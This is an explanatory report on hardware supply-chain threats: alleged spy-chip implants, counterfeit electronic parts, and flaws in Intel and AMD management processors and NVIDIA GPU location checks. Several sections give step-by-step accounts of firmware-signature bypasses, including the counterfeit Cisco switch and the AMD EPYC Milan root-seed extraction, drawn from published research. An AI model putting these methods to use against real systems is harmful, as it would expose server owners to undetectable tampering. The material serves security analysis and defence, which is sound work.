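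The audit is evidence against widespread tampering but can't rule out a few altered boards. Supermicro, which paid for the audit, didn't give the sample size in its letter, so outsiders can't work out how likely the audit was to catch a rare implant. A corrupt factory could also have changed its own copy of a design without altering Supermicro's files.

Bloomberg said in October that it stood by its story and was confident in its sources, according to Fortune's *Apple demands Bloomberg retract Chinese hardware hacking story* (2018). Bloomberg declined to comment to Business Insider on the audit.

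### "The Long Hack" and the years since

Bloomberg published a second investigation on February 12, 2021, citing 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials who said that federal agencies had been looking into Chinese exploitation of Supermicro products for years. *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (Schneier, 2021) quotes the claim that FBI agents began monitoring a small group of Supermicro workers around 2012, using warrants.

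Vumetric's *Supermicro spy chips, the sequel* (2021) lists the three main incidents. In 2010, the Defense Department supposedly found thousands of its computers sending military network data to China because of code hidden in their startup chips. In 2014, Intel found that hackers had entered its network through a server that downloaded malware from a supplier's update site. In 2015, the FBI warned several companies. The first two incidents, even if true, involve malicious code and require no added component.

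In the new article, Mike Quinn, a former executive at Cisco and Microsoft, said Air Force officials had briefed him about chips added to Supermicro boards, according to Vumetric's *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (2021). A named source is better than an anonymous one, but Quinn was describing a briefing, not a board he had examined.

Supermicro (2021) again denied the main allegations. It acknowledged that an Intel employee had once raised a concern, which Supermicro could not verify, and said it had long since replaced the update site. It also quoted the NSA as saying the agency could not confirm that "this incident" had ever occurred.

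The public evidence doesn't seem to have changed much since. In 2025, the Coalition for Prosperous America's *Distrust Grows* still described the Supermicro reports as unconfirmed, although the group favors restrictions on Chinese imports and proof would have helped its case. That year, researchers also found new flaws in how Supermicro's management controllers check firmware updates. *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* explains that attackers could use these flaws to install firmware that stays on a machine. The flaws are programming mistakes, and an attacker who can exploit them has less need for an implant.

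### Two working implants

*Much Ado About Hardware Implants* (Wood, 2018) distinguishes whether such an attack is possible from whether it happened. Two hobby-scale projects have shown that it is possible.

Trammell Hudson's *Modchips of the State*, presented in December 2018, described an implant for the wires between a server's management controller and its flash memory. Hudson found a place on a Supermicro board where a chip could replace a small resistor. According to TechSpot's *Hobbyists can plant hidden spy chips on motherboards for $200*, his version was slightly larger than the resistor and needed external wires, but he thought anyone with access to a chip factory could make a better one. He also noted that an attacker might reach the controller without producing obvious network traffic. Apple's failure to find suspicious connections is therefore good evidence against the implant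 Bloomberg described, but weaker evidence against one that avoids such traffic.

The following year, Monta Elkins added a chip from a $2 hobby circuit board to a Cisco firewall. *Adding a Hardware Backdoor to a Networked Computer* (Schneier, 2019) reports that he used a $150 soldering tool and a $40 microscope. The chip could give a remote attacker deep control of the firewall, and Elkins thought most administrators wouldn't notice it.

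Both implants refute the objection that the attack is technically impossible, but they aren't evidence that anyone tampered with a Supermicro server. Hudson opened his talk by saying that he didn't know what had really happened.

The absence of an altered board is more informative. Weaver (2018) found the story plausible on the day it appeared and expected independent confirmation within weeks, since any one company with an altered server could provide it (*The China SuperMicro Hack*). By the end of November, Schneier (2018) thought the story was probably not real, partly because no photograph of an actual chip had appeared (*That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*).

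A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose 30 companies really had altered servers, and each independently had a 10% chance of making one public. The chance that none did so would be

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%.

If the story is false, the chance of silence is 100%. Someone who initially gave the story a 50% chance of being true should then lower that to about 4%. But the 10% figure is invented, and the companies may not have acted independently. A secrecy order covering all of them would explain the silence much better than 30 separate decisions, but Apple, at least, says it was under no such order.

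### A test feature in a military chip

The ProASIC3 case is different because researchers could buy the chip and examine it in their laboratory. The ProASIC3 is a reconfigurable chip with military uses from Actel, which later became part of Microsemi. *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) reported a hidden function in the chip's test interface that gave access to the owner's circuit design. The function was in the silicon, so loading different firmware would not remove it.

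An early draft had leaked that May, setting off rumors that Chinese manufacturers had planted the backdoor, as Skorobogatov describes in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*. Microsemi replied that the chip had an internal test facility and that customers could disable access to it with the highest security setting. Schneier (2012), in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, reproduces part of the exchange, including the researchers' answer that they had extracted the key in one day and that four of the company's chip families shared it.

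Microsemi also said it checked before shipping that the function was disabled. SecurityWeek reported that The Register had asked whether the researchers tested a new chip or a used one, in which a previous owner might have left a key. That explanation is unlikely because four product families shared the key. Skorobogatov and Woods made a good case that the maker had built in a serious weakness, but they did not show that anyone had put it there to spy on customers or that a factory had added it without the maker's knowledge.

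### The Syrian radar

In September 2007, Israeli jets bombed a suspected nuclear site in Syria, and a supposedly modern radar failed to warn of them. Bloggers speculated that a chip in the radar contained a kill switch, a hidden function for disabling equipment remotely. *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (Adee, 2008) brought the idea to a much wider audience.

In the same IEEE Spectrum article, an anonymous US defense contractor made a separate claim that a European company had built a kill switch into processors used in French military equipment. The magazine could not confirm it. Later accounts sometimes connect this claim to the one about the Syrian radar, but the contractor was describing French equipment, and nobody has shown that the radar used those processors.

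Nobody has produced a chip from the radar either, and early accounts of the raid credited jamming, which requires no tampering. *A witch-hunt for trojans in our chips* (Bentham's Gaze, 2018) still called the story a rumor more than ten years after the raid. If true, it would be the best-known use of a trojan in war, which may be why papers on trojans keep mentioning it.

### Radios in solar inverters

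Inverters connect solar panels to the electricity grid. Many can receive updates over the internet, and utilities usually install firewalls to stop them from communicating directly with China, where most are made. On May 14, 2025, Reuters' *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters* reported that US experts had found communication devices not listed in the product documents of some Chinese inverters. Such devices could bypass the firewalls. One of the article's two anonymous sources said that batteries from several Chinese suppliers had also contained undocumented devices, including cellular radios.

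Reuters could not find out how many inverters and batteries the officials had examined. pv magazine could not verify the report (*Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters*, 2025), and Schneier called it "short on fact and long on innuendo" (*Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, 2025). A part may also be missing from a parts list for an ordinary reason, such as a manufacturer using one circuit board for several models. An engineer with one of the inverters could check whether the radio was connected, had a working SIM and could send commands to the inverter.

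The US government has acted anyway. *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the FCC, the communications regulator, listed foreign-made inverters as a national security threat in July. A month later, President Trump banned imports of inverters, transformers and other power equipment considered risky, according to *Trump bans foreign power equipment over national security risks* (Norman, 2026). *US working on ban targeting Chinese energy inverters* (Ma, 2026) reports that China's embassy in Washington had objected to the planned inverter ban as an overextension of national security.

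A ban on equipment isn't evidence that its maker hid a radio in it, because a government can reasonably ban equipment for what the maker could do, especially when the maker already has remote access. The German broadcaster DW reported that there was no known case of anyone using Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

### What would settle a claim

| Claim | Can outsiders examine a specimen? | What remains in dispute |
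|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | No | Whether an altered board ever existed |
| ProASIC3 | Yes | Why the function was there, and whether it was active in chips as shipped |
| Syrian radar | No | Whether tampering had anything to do with the radar's failure |
| Solar inverters | No | How many had radios, and what the radios could do |

The best evidence of an implant would include a physical specimen, as it did with the altered Ledger wallets. Investigators would also need a custody record showing where the machine came from, who opened it and who has held it since, because Elkins showed that anyone with about $200 of equipment could add a chip to a genuine device. Finding the same implant in machines from several unconnected buyers would be stronger evidence still, since one hoaxer would have trouble tampering with them all.

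Independent analysts would then have to show what the part does. FitzPatrick recalls claims that the network sockets on Raspberry Pi computers contained a backdoor, but the suspicious components were ordinary parts for handling signal and power. For the alleged Supermicro chip, two laboratories could record the data entering and leaving it, read any code it contained and compare the board with others from the same batch. They could publish the images and measurements so that other owners could check their servers. Even then, they might not learn who had installed the chip.

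The same standard should apply to Chinese allegations about NVIDIA and Intel chips. It would also matter to the overseers of an AI enforcer, because a false alarm can help an attacker. A technician who wanted to install altered servers could claim to have found implants in the genuine ones and offer to replace them. The overseers should keep the removed machines and have someone else examine them before accepting the replacements.

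## Surveys and seizures of counterfeit parts

Counterfeit chips are easier to study than disputed implants because buyers find them regularly and laboratories can take them apart. Some have ended up in military aircraft and classified computer systems.

### Four kinds of counterfeit

| Kind | What the buyer gets | How it enters stock |
|---|---|---|
| Recycled | A used chip sold as new | Scrap dealers pull it from discarded boards |
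| Re-marked | A real chip with a false label, such as a higher speed or a later date | Someone removes the old label and prints another |
| Overproduced | A chip from the genuine factory that the brand's owner never authorized | The factory makes extra units, and a broker sells them |
| Cloned | A copy of the design from another manufacturer | The copier sells it under the original brand |

Many counterfeits are both recycled and re-marked. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012), the record of a November 2011 hearing, describes how workers in Shantou, China, made them. The workers removed chips from discarded circuit boards by hand, and sometimes washed them in river water and dried them on the sidewalk. Then they sanded off the old markings, recoated the surface to hide the scratches and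 printed new markings. Dealers sold the chips in Shenzhen's markets or online.

Overproduced chips are the hardest to recognize because they come off the same production line as authorized ones. A maker may only notice that more parts are for sale than its records account for. Omnetics, a connector maker, learned that distributors in China were offering more of its products than it had ever manufactured, according to Akhoundov in *2025 Annual Report*, a survey by ERAI, which collects reports of suspect parts. That alone doesn't show whether the extra connectors were clones, relabeled parts or stock that didn't exist.

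Buyers are most exposed when they need a part that its maker has stopped producing. Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate committee, said someone repairing a 10- or 20-year-old military system may have little choice but to buy on the open market. The operators of an AI enforcer would face the same problem if they tried to keep its original machines running.

### The Senate inquiry

The committee announced its investigation in March 2011. Its staff asked large defense contractors and some of their testing companies to list the suspected counterfeits they had found in 2009 and 2010. The companies reported about 1,800 cases covering roughly a million individual parts. Staff then traced about 100 of the cases back through the supply chain. More than 70% led to China, and most of the rest led to places in Canada and Britain known for reselling Chinese parts. The hearing record doesn't show how staff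 chose the 100 cases, so the percentage may not hold for all 1,800.

One of these trails shows how little a buyer can know about a part's history. Transistors went from a dealer in Shenzhen to a British distributor, then to a Californian company, then to a broadcasting company in Massachusetts, which sent them to a recycler in 72 pounds of scrap. The recycler thought the packaging looked original and sold them as new to a Texas subcontractor, which built them into filters for Raytheon. The filters went into night-vision and targeting units for the Navy's SH-60B helicopter. Raytheon learned about the suspect transistors from the committee.

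In another case, the contractor L-3 noticed that the failure rate of a memory chip in its cockpit displays had risen from 8.5% to 27%. By then it had installed chips from the suspect batch in more than 500 displays. Boeing discovered that a chip had fallen out of its socket inside an ice detector on a P-8A patrol aircraft. The chip's supplier had sold used parts as new. The Air Force learned about the displays nearly a year later, and the Navy learned about the ice detector after more than a year and a half.

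These companies found the counterfeits because they worked badly. A dormant trojan would have given neither L-3 nor Boeing a reason to look.

In its final report in May 2012, the committee blamed the defense industry's reliance on unvetted independent distributors, according to Stars and Stripes' *Flood of Chinese counterfeit parts put US aircraft at risk, report says* (2012). It also faulted the Defense Department and its contractors for failing to detect, test or report bad parts, according to AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012).

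### Sixteen purchases by a company that didn't exist

The committee also asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, to try buying parts. GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) reports the results. Investigators invented a company with an owner, employees and a website, and joined two online trading platforms for military-grade electronics. A third platform turned them down. None of the three contacted the company's references.

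The investigators asked for quotes on three kinds of part and received responses from 396 vendors, 334 of them in China. They bought 16 parts, generally taking one of the cheapest offers, and all 16 came from China. Seven were obsolete or rare, five had a date code later than the last date of manufacture, and four had part numbers that the committee's staff had made up. An independent laboratory judged the first 12 to be suspect counterfeits, and the other four could not have been genuine because no such parts existed.

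The laboratory's results for the seven obsolete or rare parts show why a buyer needs more than one test:

| Test | Parts that failed |
|---|---|
| Visual inspection | 7 of 7 |
| Opening the package and examining the die | 6 of 7 |
| Electron microscope | 5 of 7 |
| Chemical composition | 4 of 7 |
| X-ray image | 2 of 7 |
| Size and shape of the package | 1 of 7 |
| Ability to take solder | 0 of 7 |

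On one part, a solvent uncovered traces of a different manufacturer's name and part number.

GAO warns that its sample can't be used to estimate how common counterfeits are. The investigators deliberately asked for parts that were scarce or impossible to supply, and they favored low prices. The purchases are good evidence that a careless buyer could easily get fakes from these platforms, but not that every part sold there was fake.

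### Reports in 2025 and the shortage of 2026

ERAI received reports of 748 suspect or substandard parts in 2025, compared with 1,055 in 2024. The 2024 total was the highest since 2015, according to Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report*, but it included 248 parts that the US government had reported in one batch. Without that batch, the total fell by only about 7%. These appear to be counts of part types, not individual chips, so they can't be compared with the Senate's figure of a million parts.

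About 69% of the 2025 reports involved suspected counterfeits. Roughly 60% of the reported parts were obsolete, but 36% were still in production, so buyers can't rule out counterfeits just by avoiding obsolete parts. Xilinx, which makes reconfigurable chips, was again the most targeted brand. Supermicro was among the brands reported to ERAI for the first time, though this has no evident connection to the alleged spy chips.

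Akhoundov also found that 24% of the suspected counterfeits had passed electrical tests and 12% had failed. The others apparently had no recorded result, so two-thirds of the parts with results had passed. The true share could be higher, because people reporting a part often leave out the tests it passed. It could be lower, because ERAI doesn't classify a part as a suspected counterfeit if a failed electrical test is the only evidence against it.

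Shortages tend to help counterfeiters, since buyers who can't wait for the maker turn to brokers. In June 2026, the University of Maryland's *2026 Counterfeit Parts and Materials Symposium at College Park* included a panel on the return of rationed components and long delivery times. It is too early to measure the effect on counterfeiting. ERAI published its 2025 figures in May 2026, so its 2026 count is unlikely to appear before spring 2027.

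In 2025, reports of counterfeit parts fell even though global chip sales rose by more than 25%. Akhoundov suggests that this is partly because AI-related components drove about 35% of the growth, and advanced ones are difficult to counterfeit. A boom in AI hardware may therefore not bring a matching rise in counterfeits, although AI servers also contain ordinary memory, power and networking parts, which are easier to counterfeit.

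### How many counterfeits nobody reports

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = counterfeits × share that buyers notice × share of those that they report.

ERAI's figures for 2025 imply about 515 reports of suspected counterfeits. Nobody knows what share of counterfeits buyers notice or report, so the percentages here are only illustrative. If buyers noticed half of all counterfeits and reported a tenth of those, the total number of counterfeits would be about 10,300. If they noticed 90% and reported half of those, it would be about 1,100.

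The mix of companies reporting to ERAI suggests that many cases go unreported. Independent distributors and test laboratories submitted about 80% of its reports in 2025, while companies that make finished equipment submitted less than 1%. According to an ERAI interview in SMT007 Magazine (2024), companies caught shipping counterfeits refuse to name their own supplier 32% of the time, which makes it harder to find others who bought from the same source.

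Organizations also count different things. ERAI includes substandard parts that may be genuine, while the Department of Energy (2025) excludes ordinary defective items from its analysis. A change in either total may reflect better testing or greater willingness to report, rather than a change in the number of counterfeits.

### A counterfeit switch with an implant

In 2019, an IT company found that some of its Cisco network switches had stopped working after a software upgrade. The switches were probably counterfeit, and the company asked the security firm F-Secure to check them for a backdoor. In *The Fake Cisco*, Janushkevich (2020) compared two of them with a genuine switch.

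The first counterfeit had a small extra circuit connected to a memory chip. It exploited a previously unknown flaw in the switch's startup process:

1. A security processor reads its firmware from the memory chip and checks the signature.
2. The processor reads the same firmware a second time to run it. The implant changes some of the bytes on the way.
3. The altered firmware lets a modified startup program pass its own signature check. In some cases it compares only the first two bytes of a longer value.
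4. The startup program loads Cisco's operating software, confirms that it is genuine, and then alters it in the switch's working memory so that it skips the test for authentic hardware.

Two bytes have only 65,536 possible values, so a forger can find a match by trial and error on an ordinary computer. The operating software stored on the switch was identical to Cisco's official copy, so comparing the files would not have exposed the tampering. The switches failed because the upgrade overwrote the modified startup program.

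Janushkevich concluded "with a reasonable level of confidence" that neither switch had a backdoor. The evidence is stronger for the first switch, because he could record the firmware that reached the security processor, and the only changes to it defeated the signature checks. The second switch had a redesigned circuit board. Its makers had replaced the memory chip with an unmarked one, whose encrypted contents could not be analyzed. The upgrade had also damaged the evidence on that switch before F-Secure received it.

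The first switch is important because it contained a working implant, even though its makers apparently wanted only to sell a fake. They had already found a way to get altered code past the signature check, which is difficult, and the same method could probably have given someone remote access with different code.

### Onur Aksoy's Cisco business

Onur Aksoy of Florida sold counterfeit Cisco equipment from 2013 to 2022 through at least 19 companies and about 25 storefronts on Amazon and eBay. ICE's *Leader of Scheme to Traffic in Fraudulent Networking Equipment Sentenced* (2024) describes how his suppliers in China made older or discarded devices look like newer, more expensive models. The suppliers often added pirated software and components that bypassed Cisco's checks, much like the circuit in Janushkevich's switch.

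Aksoy imported tens of thousands of devices and took in more than $100 million. ICE, the US immigration and customs agency, puts the devices' retail value in the hundreds of millions of dollars, while the Department of Justice's *United States v. Onur Aksoy* puts it at more than $1 billion. Customs officers seized about 180 shipments between 2014 and 2022, but the business kept going. His suppliers split orders into smaller parcels, and Aksoy used false delivery addresses and sent customs paperwork under the name Dave Durden.

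The equipment reached hospitals, schools and classified information systems. Investigators also found it in systems supporting F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighters, Apache helicopters, B-52 bombers and the P-8, the type of patrol aircraft that had carried the loose chip. In May 2024, a court sentenced Aksoy to six and a half years in prison. He also agreed to pay Cisco $100 million.

Many of the devices failed or never worked, which is a serious problem for a hospital or an air force. ICE doesn't mention any backdoor or spying in its account.

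### From a fake part to a trojan

The Senate cases and the Aksoy prosecution show that parts nobody has properly vetted can reach critical systems, sometimes in large numbers, but not that any of those parts contained a trojan. The high share of parts from China doesn't show that its government was involved, because the counterfeit trade has an obvious commercial motive.

However, the absence of trojans from these records is only weak reassurance. GAO's laboratory opened chips to see whether the die inside matched the label. Unlike Puschner and colleagues, it did not compare every logic cell with a layout. A genuine, unused chip with a few altered cells could have passed all the tests in the table above.

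An attacker who simply released tampered parts into the resale market and waited would have little chance of reaching a particular machine. The dealer in Shenzhen could hardly have predicted that its transistors would pass through five companies and end up in Raytheon's targeting units. But a buyer who asks hundreds of vendors for an obsolete part tells all of them what it needs. If only a few systems use the part, an attacker could guess where it is going and offer a tampered one at a good price.

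### What US defense contractors must do

Congress responded to the Senate inquiry by making contractors responsible for detecting counterfeits and paying to replace them. The main contract clause, *Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), applies directly to contractors subject to the government's cost accounting standards. They must pass its requirements on to subcontractors that buy, sell or test electronic parts.

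The clause treats an unauthorized alteration as counterfeiting if someone knowingly passes the part off as authentic and unmodified. A chip that a courier had secretly altered could therefore count as counterfeit. Contractors must train staff, inspect and test parts, track them from the original manufacturer to the government, and plan for parts that go out of production. If they suspect a counterfeit, they must report it to the contracting officer and to a database shared by government and industry. They can't return it to the seller unless it proves authentic. This rule keeps suspect parts off the market and preserves them for examination. The government may withhold payments from a contractor that lacks an acceptable system.

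A companion clause on sources covers more contracts, including purchases of commercial products. If a contractor can't verify where a part came from, it must notify the contracting officer and then inspect, test and authenticate the part, according to the National Law Review. A separate rule gives contractors 60 days to report certain items to the shared database, but SamSearch (2026) notes exemptions for some foreign contractors and for items under criminal investigation. These exemptions are another reason the totals are too low.

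In *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* (2026), the Department of War told contracting officers that, starting February 1, 2026, they were to use a revised version of the defense purchasing rules on quality assurance.

The 2023 clause tells contractors to choose tests according to the chance of receiving a counterfeit, the chance that a test will catch it, and the harm it could do. If *p* is the chance that a part is counterfeit and *d* is the chance that testing catches it, the chance of installing an undetected counterfeit is

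p × (1 − d).

If a part has a 5% chance of being counterfeit (*p*) and testing catches 80% of counterfeits (*d*), the remaining risk is 1%. But if someone has added a trojan to an otherwise genuine chip, *d* may be close to zero for the tests that contractors normally use. Buying from authorized suppliers lowers *p* by keeping brokers out of the chain. It offers little protection against tampering at the authorized factory, and authorized resellers can also sell tampered goods, as buyers of the altered Ledger wallets found. The Defense Department accredits chip makers through a separate program, partly to address the risk at the factory.

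## Audits of the Intel Management Engine, AMD's security processor and similar systems

A genuine server from an authorized seller still contains small computers that its owner doesn't fully control. Intel builds one called the Management Engine into its chipsets, and AMD builds the Platform Security Processor into its main processors. Both start before the main processor cores and run only firmware that the vendor has signed. Outside researchers have reverse-engineered this firmware for more than a decade and found serious mistakes, but nobody has shown that either company planted a secret function to spy on customers.

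### What these processors are for

The Management Engine helps start the computer, manages its power and can store encryption keys. On many business computers it also runs Active Management Technology (AMT), which lets an administrator remotely switch a machine on, see its screen or reinstall its operating system. AMT works even if the operating system has crashed or the machine is off but plugged in. Servers usually have a separate management controller for these jobs, so Intel leaves AMT out of the Engine's server firmware.

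AMD now calls its security processor the AMD Secure Processor. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes it as a small ARM processor that runs with the system's highest privileges. It checks and loads the first firmware, manages the keys that encrypt memory, and signs attestation reports for AMD's protected virtual machines.

The operating system doesn't control the Intel Management Engine or AMD's security processor, and antivirus software can't inspect the code they run. Malicious code in either one could access main memory without the operating system detecting it.

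Intel and AMD enforce their firmware signatures in similar ways. Permanent boot code in the silicon contains a fingerprint of the vendor's public key. This code reads the firmware from a flash memory chip on the circuit board and runs it only if the signature is valid. The owner can copy or erase the flash chip but can't replace the firmware with their own, because only the vendor has the private key needed to sign it. Without the firmware, most Intel computers won't start or will shut down after 30 minutes. A hobbyist tool called me_cleaner deletes most of the Management Engine's firmware but keeps the part needed for startup.

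### An empty response that opened AMT

In May 2017, Intel disclosed a flaw that Maksim Malyutin of the security firm Embedi had found in AMT. When an administrator logs in, the browser sends a 32-character code calculated from the password. AMT was supposed to compare all 32 characters with the correct code, but it compared only as many as the visitor had sent. If the visitor sent *n* characters, each with 16 possible values, a random guess would succeed with probability

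16⁻ⁿ.

A random 32-character response had about a one in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of matching, but an empty response always matched, so anyone could log in by sending one. The flaw affected versions of AMT going back to 2010, on machines where someone had set it up.

There is no evidence that anyone at Intel wrote this line of code as a deliberate backdoor, and careless programmers make this kind of error fairly often. But an engineer who wanted to hide a backdoor could have written the same line and called it a mistake. The counterfeit Cisco switch that Janushkevich examined exploited a comparison of just two bytes.

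Later that year, Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of the security company Positive Technologies ran their own code inside the Management Engine. The signature on the Engine's program did not cover a settings file that the Engine copied from the flash chip into a fixed amount of memory during startup. The Engine did not properly check the file's length, so a file that was too long overwrote nearby data and let the researchers take control.

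Intel fixed the flaw, but an attacker who could write to the flash chip could put back an older version of the firmware, which still had a valid signature. A repair technician can do this with a cheap clip-on programmer.

### The switch for government customers

In August 2017, researchers at Positive Technologies found an undocumented setting that stops most of the Management Engine soon after it starts the computer. Intel's configuration files linked the setting to High Assurance Platform, an NSA program. Intel confirmed that it had added the setting at the request of equipment manufacturers whose customers were evaluating the program, and said it did not officially support this configuration. Dell and some smaller companies later sold computers with the Engine disabled.

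The setting suggests that some government customers saw the Engine as a risk. They might have known about a backdoor, or they may have wanted to switch off complicated software they didn't need as an ordinary precaution. Part of the Engine has to run before it can stop, and Ermolov and Goryachy's flaw was in that part, so disabling the rest may not have protected against it.

### AMD's mistakes

Shen and Qin mention a security review by AMD and Google that found multiple flaws in AMD's firmware. After AMD published part of the code in 2023, the researcher Tom Dohrmann found more, including some caused by typing errors and missing input checks. Publishing the code evidently helped outsiders find mistakes, but owners still needed AMD to sign the corrections.

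In 2025, Google researchers disclosed EntrySign, a weakness in how AMD checked updates to microcode, the low-level instructions inside the main processor. AMD had used an example key from a public standard instead of a secret one, so the researchers could forge updates. They demonstrated this by making the processor's random number instruction always return 4.

### Extracting the root secret from EPYC Milan

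The most serious recent result concerns EPYC Milan, a generation of server processors that AMD launched in 2021. Each one has a secret 256-bit number, the root seed, burned into fuses on the chip. The processor uses the seed to make the key that signs its attestation reports, and the key changes with the firmware version. In simplified form,

s₂₅₅ = root seed, and sᵥ₋₁ = H(sᵥ),

where *v* is the version number and H is a hash function that nobody can practically reverse. Firmware at version 5 receives s₅. It can calculate s₄ but not s₆, so an attacker who takes over old firmware shouldn't be able to forge a report from newer firmware. Someone who has the root seed can forge a report from any version, including ones AMD hasn't released yet.

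Shen and Qin extracted the seed using only software. They began by getting their own code to run on the security processor:

1. They used the server's management controller to write an old, genuinely signed version of AMD's firmware to the flash chip.
2. They changed the key that decrypts this firmware. Milan checks the signature on the encrypted file, so the signature stayed valid even though the file now decrypted to nonsense.
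3. They tried different keys until the first 32 bits of the nonsense happened to form an instruction to jump to another address. This takes about 2³² attempts, or a few minutes.
4. The jump led to the researchers' own code. The boot code had copied it into memory earlier and rejected it for lacking a valid signature, but had not erased it.

Controlling two instructions would have taken about 2⁶⁴ attempts, which is impractical, but they needed only one.

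The security processor blocks reads of the fuses that hold the seed, but Shen and Qin found that it doesn't block writes to them. Writing can change a 0 to a 1 but not back again. They set one bit to 1, restarted the machine and checked whether its signing key had changed. If it had, the bit was originally 0; otherwise it was already 1. Repeating this for all 256 bits reveals the whole seed, which would take about 21 hours at five minutes per restart.

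This method should also leave evidence, because it ends with every bit of the seed on the chip set to 1. The processor has then lost its original identity, and its own reports should no longer pass AMD's checks, though the attacker can still sign reports in the old identity. Shen and Qin's other method avoids this damage by burning the fingerprint of their own public key into a different set of fuses. They can then sign firmware with version number 255, which receives the root seed directly.

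The researchers reported the first stage to AMD in January 2026 and the second in April, and AMD published a notice about the first stage in May. AMD replied that the second stage needed no action because it depended on the first, which exploited a flaw AMD had disclosed in 2021. But AMD's 2021 fix left old firmware vulnerable and relied on the version system to stop that firmware from producing newer keys, and the second stage defeats that system. AMD can't replace the permanent boot code in processors it has already sold.

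Newer EPYC generations also check the decrypted firmware, which blocks the first stage. But anyone who relies on a Milan processor's attestation now has to consider that its operator could have forged the report without opening the case, unlike in the interposer attacks of 2025, which required physical access to the memory.

According to Shen and Qin, someone could also use the first stage to hide code in an EPYC server or in certain Threadripper PRO workstations before delivery, and the machine would start normally. Server owners who check attestation can detect the old firmware, but the workstations lack the versioned keys that make this possible. AMD recommends rewriting the flash chip with official firmware.

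AMD also offers Platform Secure Boot, which permanently ties a processor to one computer maker's signing key. Most motherboard makers leave it off. If a maker turns it on, the processor won't work on another maker's board, which could be a problem for someone keeping an old server running with salvaged parts.

### Malware in the management systems

In June 2017, Microsoft reported that PLATINUM, a hacking group active in South and Southeast Asia, was using AMT to move files between computers it had already infected. AMT has its own access to the network hardware, so the traffic bypassed any firewall running on the infected computer. The group needed administrator credentials but no flaw in AMT, which it used much as Intel had designed it.

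The iLOBleed malware went further by changing the management controller's firmware. The Iranian security company Amnpardaz found it in iLO 4, the controller in some older HPE servers, and described it in December 2021. The malware repeatedly erased the servers' disks. When administrators tried to update the firmware, iLOBleed blocked the update but displayed the new version number. The deception was detectable because the login page still had the old version's design.

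iLO 4 lacked a signature check built permanently into the silicon, so the attackers could alter the code that was supposed to check signatures. HPE added a permanent check in the next generation. A check like this protects owners from malware such as iLOBleed, but it also prevents them from installing firmware of their own.

Attackers still target management controllers. In June 2025, the US agency CISA added a login flaw in MegaRAC, controller software that many server makers use, to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

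### Chinese allegations against Intel and NVIDIA

In October 2024, the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry group with close ties to the country's internet regulator, called for a security review of Intel's products. It cited repeated flaws in Intel's processors and described the Management Engine as a backdoor. It also argued that the switch for government customers let the United States protect its own computers while leaving everyone else's exposed. Intel replied that it had always put product safety and quality first and would stay in contact with the Chinese authorities.

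Most of the association's technical points were already public, and some were fair criticisms. It did not present a hidden command, a recording of suspicious traffic or an altered chip that other laboratories could check.

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 accelerator. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act that May, and some commentators also wanted a kill switch. NVIDIA answered that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). The company argued that hackers could also exploit such features.

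The regulator published no technical evidence against the H20. A bill requiring tracking in future chips is not evidence of a hidden tracker in existing ones, and might even suggest that its sponsors didn't think one was there. But outsiders can't fully verify NVIDIA's denial, because much of the company's firmware is closed.

NVIDIA may have privately been less doubtful about tracking. In March 2026, an industry association it belongs to called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that NVIDIA's representatives had told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to MIT Technology Review's questions.

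### NVIDIA's location checks

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that non-US "neoclouds", companies that rent out GPUs, would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. The software's records will help with US export audits, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). When NVIDIA first described the software in late 2025, it was an optional tool for finding faults and wasted power.

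An operator installs a software agent on each server, which collects data such as temperature, power use and errors and sends it to NVIDIA. The agent also requests an attestation report from the GPU, and NVIDIA's own service marks the report as a pass or a fail. NVIDIA offers this check only for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, although the software also runs on the older Hopper generation.

The company hasn't disclosed exactly how it determines location, as Antipov (2026), in *Маячок в видеокарте?*, points out. TechInformed cites a Reuters report that an earlier version used the time a machine took to communicate with NVIDIA's servers. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds for the round trip must come from a distance of at most

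100 × t kilometers.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip that sent it is within 1,000 kilometers, which rules out mainland China. A reply after 40 milliseconds could have come from 4,000 kilometers away, so it doesn't rule out mainland China. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make it seem closer.

This works only if the GPU itself has to produce the reply. If the agent answers instead, a smuggler could put a cheap computer in Malaysia to reply on behalf of GPUs in China. It would be safer to send each GPU a new random number and time how long the signed answer takes to come back. NVIDIA's manual mentions a server address for such random numbers, but that doesn't show that NVIDIA times the answers.

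Operators can also stop the agent or disconnect it from NVIDIA's service with a single command, according to the *Usage* page of NVIDIA's software manual. They enter the name of each machine's "compute zone" themselves, so the name isn't evidence of the machine's location. NVIDIA would presumably notice if a known GPU stopped reporting, but a stolen GPU that was never enrolled would send nothing. The company will keep inspecting customers' sites in person, which should help with both problems.

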